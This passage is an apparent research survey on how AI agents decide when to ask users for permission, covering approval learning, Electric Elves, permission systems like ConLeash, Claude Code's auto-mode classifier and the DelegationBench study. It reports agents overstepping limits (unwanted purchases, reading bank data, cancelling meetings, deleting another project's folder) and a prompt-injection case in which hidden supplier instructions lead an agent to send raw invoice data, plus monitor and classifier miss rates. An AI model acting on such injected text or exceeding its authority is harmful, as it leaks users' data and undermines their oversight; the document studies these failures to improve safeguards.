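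Hedwig also infers a general preference from the approval rate. If a developer approves at least 90 percent of proposals, Hedwig stops asking them to approve low-risk plans, on the assumption that they want fewer check-ins. Someone who approves 97 percent of proposals, the average for Claude Code, would have about a 98 percent chance of reaching this threshold in any 20 decisions, if the decisions were independent. The rule would therefore apply to almost everyone, including people who approve by reflex and people who approve readily but like to be asked. Hedwig limits the harm by still asking about plans that involve security or files the developer has shown less trust in.

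### Predicting when people step in

An agent could also learn from the moments when people take over without being asked. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a data set of 400 sessions. Twenty people each completed ten standard web tasks and ten of their own with an agent in their browser. The agent highlighted each step before taking it, and the person could pause the agent or do the step themselves.

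People intervened when the agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop, when it was doing something that didn't suit them, or when the page was too complicated for it. Only the second reason is clearly about preferences, and even then the person may just have left out a detail. Some participants realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. An intervention is therefore not the same as a wish to be asked, and a more capable agent would cause fewer interventions even if its user's delegation preferences stayed the same.

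The researchers grouped participants by how often they intervened, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened. "Hands-on" users intervened often and then alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made brief corrections and handed the task back. "Takeover" users seldom intervened, but when they did, they tended to finish the task themselves. A takeover suggests more strongly than a brief correction that the user would rather do the task alone.

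Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Predictor | Interventions predicted | False alarms | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 of 37 | 0 | 85.3% |
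| Always ask | 37 of 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 of 37 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason | 21 of 37 | 74 | 64.1% |

The best trained model was exactly as accurate as never asking, because it correctly predicted eight interventions but also raised eight false alarms. It missed almost four in five interventions. The paper reports an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percent over untrained models, but these are percentage points, and the untrained models were right only 18 to 24 percent of the time. The untrained Gemma, for instance, would have asked at nearly every step.

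Step accuracy is a poor way to choose between the models because it treats a false alarm and a missed intervention as equally bad. Gemini predicted 13 more interventions than the trained Gemma but raised 66 more false alarms, or about five for each extra intervention. Five needless queries are too many to prevent one unwanted step when someone is checking a film time, but they would be well justified if the step were a payment. All the general-purpose models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may predict interventions better.

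The researchers also put their models into a working browser agent, which asked the user only when it predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than participants in the first study had rated the original agent. Agreement that the agent saved time was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for the original. However, 12 of the 16 had never used the original agent, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Users also had to watch the original continuously, so they may have liked the new version because it let them look away. Comparing the new version with one that asked equally often but at random moments would have shown whether the predictions made a difference.

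## What goes wrong when a few answers are stretched too far?

A predictor can be right most of the time and still do serious harm when it applies a few answers to a case they don't fit. This happened around 2000 with Electric Elves, a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give talks. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how the first version learned from users' answers and why they replaced it.

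### Two decision trees and a cancelled meeting

Whenever Friday had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (flowcharts that a program derives from examples), one to predict the right action and one to predict whether to ask. Friday therefore learned delegation preferences from direct answers, which are better evidence than the approvals most agents get.

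Early tests were promising. But when Friday asked and the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. In round-the-clock use, the system then made some dramatic mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a query timed out.
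- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Scerri and colleagues blame overgeneralization for the director's meeting and the unwanted presentation. A decision tree can separate cases only by differences that mattered in its examples. If a user's examples all concern routine meetings, the tree can't learn to treat a meeting with the director differently. An ordinary decision tree also counts every wrong prediction as one error, so a wrongly cancelled meeting counts the same as a needless five-minute delay.

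The time limit made things worse because Friday treated a lack of reply as permission to act alone. It asked the user in cases where it had learned that the user wanted to decide, so acting alone in those cases was most likely to be a false allow. The researchers thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle all this, but only with a very large number of examples.

### Planning for an unanswered question

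The replacement worked out in advance what to do if nobody replied. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time, ask again, and decide alone only at the end. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. For a plan that asks once and then lets the agent decide, the expected value is:

sum over reply times of P(reply then) × (quality of the user's decision − cost of the wait) + P(no reply) × (quality of the agent's decision − cost of the full wait)

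The quality of a decision takes into account how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The cost of the wait is mostly other people's wasted time. For a small meeting with the user in their office, the model gave these values:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | −277 |
| Ask, then decide alone | 41.9 |
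| Ask, postpone the meeting, then decide alone | 42.05 |

Asking first was not always worthwhile. It had the same value as deciding alone when the user was away from the department and would play a passive part in a large meeting.

Friday planned with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. A wrong cancellation carried a high penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. It also ruled out postponing any meeting a fourth time.

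Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated any of the four mistakes, and its remaining errors were typically asking a few minutes too early. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the researchers were among the users. The new version also no longer used people's answers to learn when to ask. It relied on penalties and probabilities set by its designers, plus any restrictions that users added. Its success is therefore evidence for weighing the harm of mistakes and planning for users not replying, but not for learning a delegation boundary from a few answers.

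### Ways to stretch an answer

Mara's five approvals for archiving newsletters could lead her assistant to delete them too, since both actions clear the inbox. Even a permission system that doesn't learn can extend an answer to a riskier action. *Options, Not Clicks*, which presents a permission system called ConLeash, points out that an "always allow" for a file tool covers both listing and deleting files if one tool does both. Matt Robb's standing approval for Marketplace messages also covered a message that sent a stranger to his building.

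An earlier answer can also fail to apply because the context has changed. The ConLeash researchers collected 50 work sessions from six developers. In one, the agent was working in project A's folder and later deleted a folder belonging to project B. Deleting a folder is an ordinary file operation, but the user's earlier consent covered only project A. Applying answers outside their original context probably also explains why Wu and colleagues predicted one user's answers with only 49 percent accuracy.

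Another mistake is to treat a choice made on one occasion as a lasting wish. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes an editor for an assistant's memory that labels each item as a one-off choice or an explicit preference. With the user's permission, the assistant may use a one-off choice in later recommendations, but it may never treat that choice as a lasting preference. Even an explicit preference counts as one only for the original task. These rules prevent the mistake, but they also prevent most learning. All seven of Mara's answers were one-off choices, so her assistant couldn't infer any standing preference from them. Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals supports the same caution, though a looser design could treat many careful approvals as a reason to ask about a standing rule.

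Answers also go out of date, as Mara's newsletter approvals would if a new job changed what she wanted to read. An approval can go out of date even if her wishes stay the same, because the world can change. Suppose she approves sending a budget to the "project team" list, and a contractor joins the list before the message goes out. The tool call is the one she approved, but it now sends the budget to somebody she didn't have in mind. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent.

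### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Errors are hardest to detect when every step looks acceptable. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user permits that tool and that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An agent that had learned from ten earlier approvals to send reports to this auditor would have no reason to stop.

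To test what reviewers need to see, the researchers had 80 volunteers each use one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions. Half of the requests violated the user's original instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
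| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked together, with the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers more facts accounted for most of the improvement, but it more than doubled the time they took. Organizing the same facts around the action's effect may have helped further, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fuller interfaces.

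Even with the best interface, about one unsafe request in four got through. Real users might do worse, because unsafe requests are much rarer in daily life and people who hardly ever see them tend to stop looking for them.

The researchers also built a monitor that records which data went into each file. When it could block actions, the number of runs in which an agent carried out a violation fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one language model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps when it had a memory of earlier steps, but only 16 when it didn't. An agent that predicts approval one action at a time also lacks this memory, however many answers it has learned from. The tests used two small models and scripted attacks, so the rates may not apply to current agents.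 Tracking also has to be thorough, because when the records had gaps and the monitor blocked every case it couldn't judge, agents completed only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks.

### Turning one decision into a rule

Some permission systems deliberately generalize from single decisions. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) present software for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions. They built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a user's decision about a particular case into a broader rule. Yan (2026) writes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the simulations show a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

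*Janus* gives an example in its introduction. Somebody emails an agent and asks it to forward the details of a family reunion, and only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. Suppose the user, Mara, recognizes her cousin's address and approves. An assistant could reasonably generalize her decision to "forward reunion details to relatives who ask". But the next person to ask may only claim to be a relative, and the assistant can't check. The rule leaves out the most important condition, which is that Mara recognized the sender.

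Brigham and colleagues found that users' input could make agents considerably safer and that help from AI could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every context, and they concluded that designers must account for permission fatigue. The users were simulated, so the results can show how a design fails but not how often it would fail with real people.

ConLeash generalizes more cautiously. When a user approves an action on one file, it can offer to extend the permission to that file's folder or to a larger part of the project, and the user picks the scope. The paper also describes an ideal version that would find the fewest rules consistent with every past decision. This is a sensible way to summarize a mixture of approvals and refusals, but it is risky when nearly every answer is an approval. "Archive newsletters" and "do anything with email" are each a single rule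 that fits all five of Mara's answers about email, so counting rules gives the agent no reason to prefer the narrower one.

### Users write broad rules too

People also overgeneralize when they set rules themselves. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A shell command is a text instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any command starting with the name of a programming language, such as Python. In practice this is almost as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

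The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62 percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Not all of these users made a mistake. A programmer who works in an isolated environment with good backups may have decided that broad permission is worth the risk. Anthropic also published the figures as part of its case for replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier. But many of the rules probably began with a single annoying prompt. A learner that treated "allow anything in Python" as a considered preference would copy the user's overgeneralization and might extend it. Claude Code ignores allow-rules this broad in auto mode, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode.

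### Narrower rules

Narrow scope is the safeguard with the best evidence. The ConLeash evaluation replayed 50 sessions containing 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which were labelled as going beyond what the user had previously authorized. ConLeash caught 278 of these, while a standing "always allow" for the tool caught none because it approves everything the tool does.

If each of those led to a query, users would have answered five or six more per session than with "always allow". But narrow rules still save queries compared with asking every time. In the researchers' study with 16 people, ConLeash let 41.9 percent of tool calls through because they fell within an earlier permission. Participants were also more willing to set standing rules, choosing a limited "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions, compared with 13.3 percent when the only version covered the whole tool.

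The 278 out of 291 result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined a boundary crossing in the same terms ConLeash uses to detect one. Nobody asked the six developers which crossings they would have minded, and some of the extra queries were surely needless.

Narrow permissions don't always require more questions. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes that giving an agent a task should automatically authorize only the specific operations the task implies, such as a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob, rather than transfers in general. This keeps a single task from creating a standing permission, but it doesn't determine whether Mara wants to see the transfer first.

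### Expiry and occasional re-asking

An agent can limit the damage from outdated answers by letting its rules expire. Suppose Mara eventually has 20 standing rules, each covering something that comes up often. If her assistant asks her to renew each rule when it runs out, and she reads the question properly, the trade-off looks like this:

| Each rule lasts | Renewal questions per year | Average time before the agent learns of a change |
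|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 243 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 81 | 45 days |
| One year | 20 | 6 months |

There is little direct evidence about expiry. ConLeash can't express a permission such as "allow for today", which its designers list as a limitation. Ou's simulated learner gave less weight to older answers, but that alone wasn't enough to keep it up to date. Short expiry periods would make sense where mistakes are serious, and long ones for matters like newsletters.

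A permission can also lapse when circumstances change. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes a program called EffectGuard that does a trial run of a risky action and asks the user to approve its actual effects. Just before the real run, it checks that the effects are still within what the user approved. For the budget email, Mara would approve a list of recipients, and EffectGuard would stop the message after the contractor joined, because the contractor wasn't on that list. Mara would get an extra question only when something had changed, but EffectGuard can't detect a change in her wishes.

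The alternative to expiry is to ask again about a few actions, chosen at random, and continue with the rest. If ten newsletters arrive each day and the assistant asks about one in 50, it will ask 73 questions a year and take an average of five days to discover a changed preference. Asking about every fiftieth newsletter would halve that delay for the same number of questions. However, a fixed schedule can consistently miss some newsletters. If the fiftieth always arrives in the evening, the assistant will never ask about one that comes in the morning.

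The support for re-asking comes from the proofs about one-sided feedback and from Ou's simulation, neither of which involved tired people. If Mara noticed only 17 percent of unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, the assistant would need about six random checks on average before she objected, and the five days would become a month.

### Stricter evidence where mistakes are permanent

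By the earlier calculation, an agent needs 98 approvals of folder erasures before it can erase a folder without asking, and no user will answer that many requests. In practice, the agent should ask before every irreversible action unless the user has explicitly said otherwise, and it should never count approvals of reversible actions towards permission for irreversible ones.

Asking before every irreversible action probably gives more protection per query than any other safeguard. At the rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample, it would add about eight queries per thousand tool calls, though more for an assistant that sends a lot of email. The assistant can avoid the query by choosing a reversible version of the action when there is one.

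Electric Elves offers some practical support, since Friday made no more disastrous cancellations once a wrong one carried a heavy penalty. Some current products separate actions in a similar way. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts an agent's tools into those that read, write and delete, and administrators can set a tool to run freely, ask first or never run. Permission to archive would then not cover deletion. But the categories don't quite match the harm an action can do, because a tool that sends messages would probably count as "write" even though nobody can take back a message the recipient has read.

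### Showing the rule and taking it back

An agent that has inferred a rule can show it to the user before applying it. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* explains that a preview checks whether the user's understanding of a setting matches what the software will do. Mara's assistant might write, "I'll archive all newsletters without asking, including ones with tickets or vouchers. I won't delete any." The mention of tickets and vouchers matters most, because Mara might otherwise accept "archive all newsletters" without thinking of them.

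Including the preview in a query the agent was going to send anyway adds no extra question, but the query takes longer to read. Evidence that the preview works is thin. People who used ConLeash rated their confidence about the scope of their permissions at a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for ordinary prompts, but they may have been wrong. The paper with the invoice example warns that a summary can itself mislead, and suggests testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false ones.

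Taking a rule back should be at least as easy as granting it, and Hedwig tries to ensure this by letting users withdraw trust for a single topic. But removing a rule from the settings page doesn't necessarily remove it from the agent. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested nine language models as agents whose memory still contained a revoked policy. When software filtered out the policy before the model could read it, agents ran a dangerous tool in 8 of 360 trials (2.2 percent). When the policy stayed in memory and a guard at the tool itself tried to refuse dangerous commands, agents ran the tool in 62 of 360 trials (17.2 percent), which was statistically no better than having no protection.

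If Mara cancels the newsletter rule but her past approvals stay in the training data, an assistant that learns from them may soon infer the same rule again. The assistant therefore also has to remove or outweigh those approvals.

Easy revocation requires no queries until Mara uses it, and then the assistant has to start asking again. It helps only if she notices something is wrong. She could easily notice an unwanted purchase, but might not miss an archived newsletter for months.

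### Limits that answers can't loosen

Users of Electric Elves could set limits that Friday had to obey, even when it calculated that another action would be better. Some ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask them in particular situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would always answer. Friday had to find the best plan within these limits, so it also ruled out any action that could later lead to a forbidden situation. Scerri and colleagues proved that their planning method respects the limits, given its model of what each action can lead to.

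The same idea works fairly well with limits that people write in ordinary language. In the ConLeash study, the 16 participants wrote 48 limits, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone else, and the system correctly enforced 45. It failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". In a larger test with mostly artificial sessions, it blocked 341 of 356 steps that broke a limit. Some failures came from distinctions the software couldn't make. For instance, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events because it had no way to tell which email addresses belonged to the user's organization.

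Claude Code's auto mode also has limits of this kind. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a reflexive approval in the middle of a task can't authorize it.

A fixed limit needs no approval queries, but it blocks every action it covers, including any the user would have welcomed. Mara's single refusal of a 60-dollar purchase is too little evidence for a fixed limit such as a permanent ban on spending. Her assistant could instead ask her once whether it may ever spend money without her approval.

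## Do written rules or a general-purpose reviewer work better than learning?

If Mara's assistant asks whether it may ever spend money without her approval, it is asking her for a rule. She could go further and set rules for everything she cares about, or leave the decisions to an automatic reviewer that applies the same standard to everyone. Either way, the assistant wouldn't have to infer her wishes from seven answers.

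### The case for written rules

A written rule works from the first day. Mara can forbid any use of her savings before the assistant proposes one. The rule applies the same way when she is tired, and she can read and change it.

Language models are also good at following explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy determined whether they should act or ask. Each model's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3 and 100 percent. The models made six mistakes in total, all by asking when they should have acted.

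Connecting a plain-language rule to an agent's tools is harder. If Mara writes "never delete anything", software has to work out which of the assistant's tools can delete things. Yan's program does this by having a language model read each tool's name, description and input format. In a simulation, a "never" rule for a kind of action failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that could perform it, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of those that couldn't. Sending the doubtful tools to the user instead reduced the missed tools to 11 percent but raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7 percent. The test deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary assistant's tools would probably cause fewer errors. But the program considers only what a tool can do, so it can't distinguish a call that deletes a duplicate from one that deletes the only copy.

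### Four rules for a day of eighteen actions

Yan then tested how people use such rules, with actions matched to rules by hand so that software errors couldn't affect the results. In August 2026, 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning the task didn't call for them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

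One group of participants approved or refused each action individually. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

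| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Queries per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automatic review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers late and put them all in the rule-writing group instead of assigning them at random. Among randomly assigned participants, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points.

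The rules reduced the number of queries but didn't reliably save time, partly because the study lasted only one simulated day. Rule-writers spent about 98 seconds answering queries and 31 seconds setting rules. If they kept the same rules and worked at the same pace on a second day, they would spend about a third less time than people who approved everything.

### A preference without a commitment

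The rules blocked so little because they left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Thirteen of the day's actions fell under one of the four categories, giving 455 decisions across 35 people. The rules settled only 16 percent of these and left the other 381 to the participants.

The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

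Choosing "allow" or "never" commits a person to a decision about future actions before they know what those actions will be, while choosing "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case. Many of Yan's participants had a preference but didn't commit to it. Before the simulation, everyone answered two questions about each of the four categories. In 22 instances, a rule-writer answered "do it automatically" to both questions or "never" to both, but they turned that answer into a rule in only 11 of them.

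When no rule covered an action, rule-writers often approved it even when they had earlier said the assistant should never take actions of that kind. The assistant asked about 56 such actions, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may have just clicked "allow". The study can't distinguish the two.

Committing to a "never" rule would have helped most with private information. The task didn't require the assistant to read bank transactions or private messages, so the rule would have blocked both without stopping anything useful. But 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask", and most of them then approved each request. If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category and made the same decisions on everything else, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40 to 54 percent, about the same share as automatic review blocked.

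Participants had sensible reasons not to commit. They didn't know which actions were coming, and the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. In Mara's case, "never send anything" would block both a reply to her sister and one to the dentist's receptionist. People might commit more readily to narrower rules, such as one for purchases under 20 dollars, but they would have to write more of them.

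The finding that rules gave weaker protection also depends on what counts as protection. Yan measured whether the assistant stayed within the assigned task, but an action outside the task isn't always unwanted. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about a phone call to confirm the flight approved it, as did most people in the other groups. If the goal is to follow a person's delegation preferences, an action they just approved isn't a false allow unless they approved it by reflex. A better measure is how often the outcome matched what the person had said beforehand about that kind of action, and on that measure the rules did no better than automatic review.

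When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, rule-writers approved it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for people who were asked to approve every action and 46.1 percent for people with a reviewer. This difference remains unexplained. It may partly arise because rule-writers who had chosen "never" for an action got no query about it, but even counting those blocked actions, 60.4 percent of this group's overreaching actions went ahead. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected and read the remaining queries less carefully. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

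### One reviewer for everybody

With a shared reviewer, the user doesn't have to write rules or answer many queries, and the reviewer doesn't get tired. Its developer can also use a mistake in one user's session to improve it for everyone. In the planted-command experiment, Claude Code's auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

Auto mode settles each action at the first step that applies, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains:

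1. If the action matches one of the user's own rules, Claude Code allows it, asks or refuses accordingly, apart from a few safety exceptions.
2. If the action only reads something or edits a file in the project folder, it normally goes ahead.
3. Anything else goes to the classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block it.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It looks for actions that are destructive, hard to undo or directed outside the user's own environment, then looks for evidence that the user asked for that exact action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history of a project, but a direct request to overwrite it does.

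When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can also review recently blocked actions and tell the agent to retry one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the original version. A fast first check stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A slower check then reviewed whatever the first had stopped, which reduced that to 0.4 percent. But in a small sample of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the two checks together missed 17 percent, or about nine, compared with 6.6 percent for the fast check alone.

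In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes from a vague request and sometimes from their earlier approval of a similar action. Systems designed to learn from approvals overgeneralize in the same way. A reviewer that considers what users say and approve has to determine which actions each statement or approval covers, even if it keeps no lasting record of anyone's preferences.

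Auto mode began as a research preview on March 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and opened to all Claude Code users in July. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. These apps also do everyday work such as browsing, so auto mode, which was built for programmers, now also reviews actions for people like Mara. For this work, Anthropic lets users approve each action, leave the review to auto mode, or have no review.

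### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. The agent had caused serious harm without an explicit request in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

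The gap is large and appeared at every level of harm Anthropic examined. But auto mode was opt-in at the time, so users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or have used it for safer work. They may equally have used it for longer and riskier tasks, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's benefit.

The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. Suppose 1,000 people work in each mode and the agent does serious unrequested harm in six sessions in each. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6 and 2.4 percent even though the amount of harm is the same. Anthropic published neither the total number of sessions nor the share it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule out that flagging explains the difference.

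Auto mode probably prevents more disasters than a typical user clicking through prompts, based on this comparison and the planted commands. The evidence is weaker for careful users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Judging danger and knowing what someone wants to keep

Almost nobody wants their database deleted, so a general-purpose reviewer can learn to prevent that without knowing whose database it is. But suppose Mara tells her assistant to sort out her friend's birthday, and it buys the present she wanted to choose herself. The purchase fits the task, costs little and is easy to return, so the reviewer has no reason to stop it. In the cost rule, the reviewer can estimate *F*, the harm from a wrong action, reasonably well, but it cannot estimate *v*, what making the decision is worth to a particular person.

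A shared reviewer can also be too strict. In Yan's study, the reviewer was a language model that compared each action with the task. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but also three that the task required: moving a promotional email to the trash, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport. Because the reviewer passed flagged actions to the participant, the participant could still approve the required ones. If it had blocked them outright, it would have stopped more than a quarter of the actions the task required.

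Participants approved some of the flagged actions. Half of the people in that group agreed to the 12-dollar travel insurance and half refused it. A good reviewer can tell from the instructions whether a purchase was part of the task, but not whether a particular user would like the insurance anyway.

### What a model decides without rules

A product could also do without a separate reviewer and rely on the agent's own judgment about when to ask. DelegationBench tests this judgment with 156 scenarios, each of which gives a model an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally ran ten models from five families on the scenarios, five times each.

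The models' responses matched those of most of the three annotators in 50.6 to 73.4 percent of cases. Always asking for permission would have scored 47.7 percent. Pochampally also compared each annotator with the other two. When those two agreed, the third matched them 73.8 to 79.8 percent of the time. The best model therefore matched the annotators almost as often as they matched one another.

But a high score doesn't show that a model bases its choices on the right things. To show this, Pochampally wrote a crude rule after looking at the scenarios. The rule was to ask for information if the text contained certain phrases about missing facts, ask for permission if a risky word appeared outside the instruction, and otherwise act. It matched the annotators in 69.1 percent of cases, more often than eight of the ten models did.

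The benchmark's matched pairs show that the keyword rule misses most changes in context. The two scenarios in each of the 48 pairs are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. The keyword rule changed its decision in only 9 pairs, while the models' decisions became more cautious in 46 to 71 percent of them. The model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, didn't change its decision in any of the 12 pairs that tested higher stakes. However, many of the pairs about stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way, so the results for those features are rough.

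Small changes in presentation also affected the models' decisions. When Pochampally gave the models the same decision in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by 4 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model. For models near the top of that range, the wording of a prompt could matter more than anything about the user.

### Asking less when it counts

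The models were also less cautious when they had to do the work. For 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally stopped showing the proposed action and gave each model the task itself, along with 15 simulated tools. The model could still put a question to the user at any point. All ten models asked less often than they had when judging. These are the rates for five of them:

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Stopped to ask when acting |
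|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. When judging, the models read a list of options that included asking for permission. When acting, they received no reminder that permission might matter, and they could sometimes choose a milder action than the one in the original scenario, which would make asking less necessary. Even so, a developer who measured caution only by having a model judge proposed actions could greatly overestimate how often the product will ask for permission.

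A separate reviewer avoids part of this problem because it has only one job and sees every action it covers in the same format. This is a good reason not to rely on the working agent alone to decide when to ask.

The questions that models did ask were often hard to answer with a button. Of 227 questions that Pochampally followed up, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the model went ahead after a plain "yes" in 117 of those cases. The other 107 questions offered a choice, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for facts. If an agent recorded "yes" to one of these as an approval, it might be unclear what the user had approved.

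### What no common standard can settle

The annotators' disagreements limit how well any general reviewer can do. All three students gave the same response in 79 of the 156 scenarios. In 70 they split two to one, and in 7 each gave a different response.

Some of these splits concern only the reason for holding back, which matters less to the user than whether the agent should act at all. Each pair of annotators disagreed about whether it should act in 20 to 26 percent of scenarios, and the three were split in 53 scenarios. In those 53, any common standard would make the wrong decision for at least one annotator. Even a reviewer that always sided with the majority would go against 53 of their 468 individual judgments, or about 11 percent.

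A more varied group than these three students would probably disagree more, but some of the disagreement must be carelessness or different readings of the text. The students were also judging invented users' affairs instead of their own. The 11 percent therefore only roughly indicates how much is left for learning to improve.

The ten models agreed with one another about whether to act more than the three annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.685 versus 0.543). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each model's answer summarizes five attempts, but they suggest that asking several models for a second opinion won't reveal where people differ. The models were just as consistent in scenarios where the annotators disagreed as in those where the annotators agreed, so a model's certainty doesn't indicate that users share its view.

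### Effort, transparency and control

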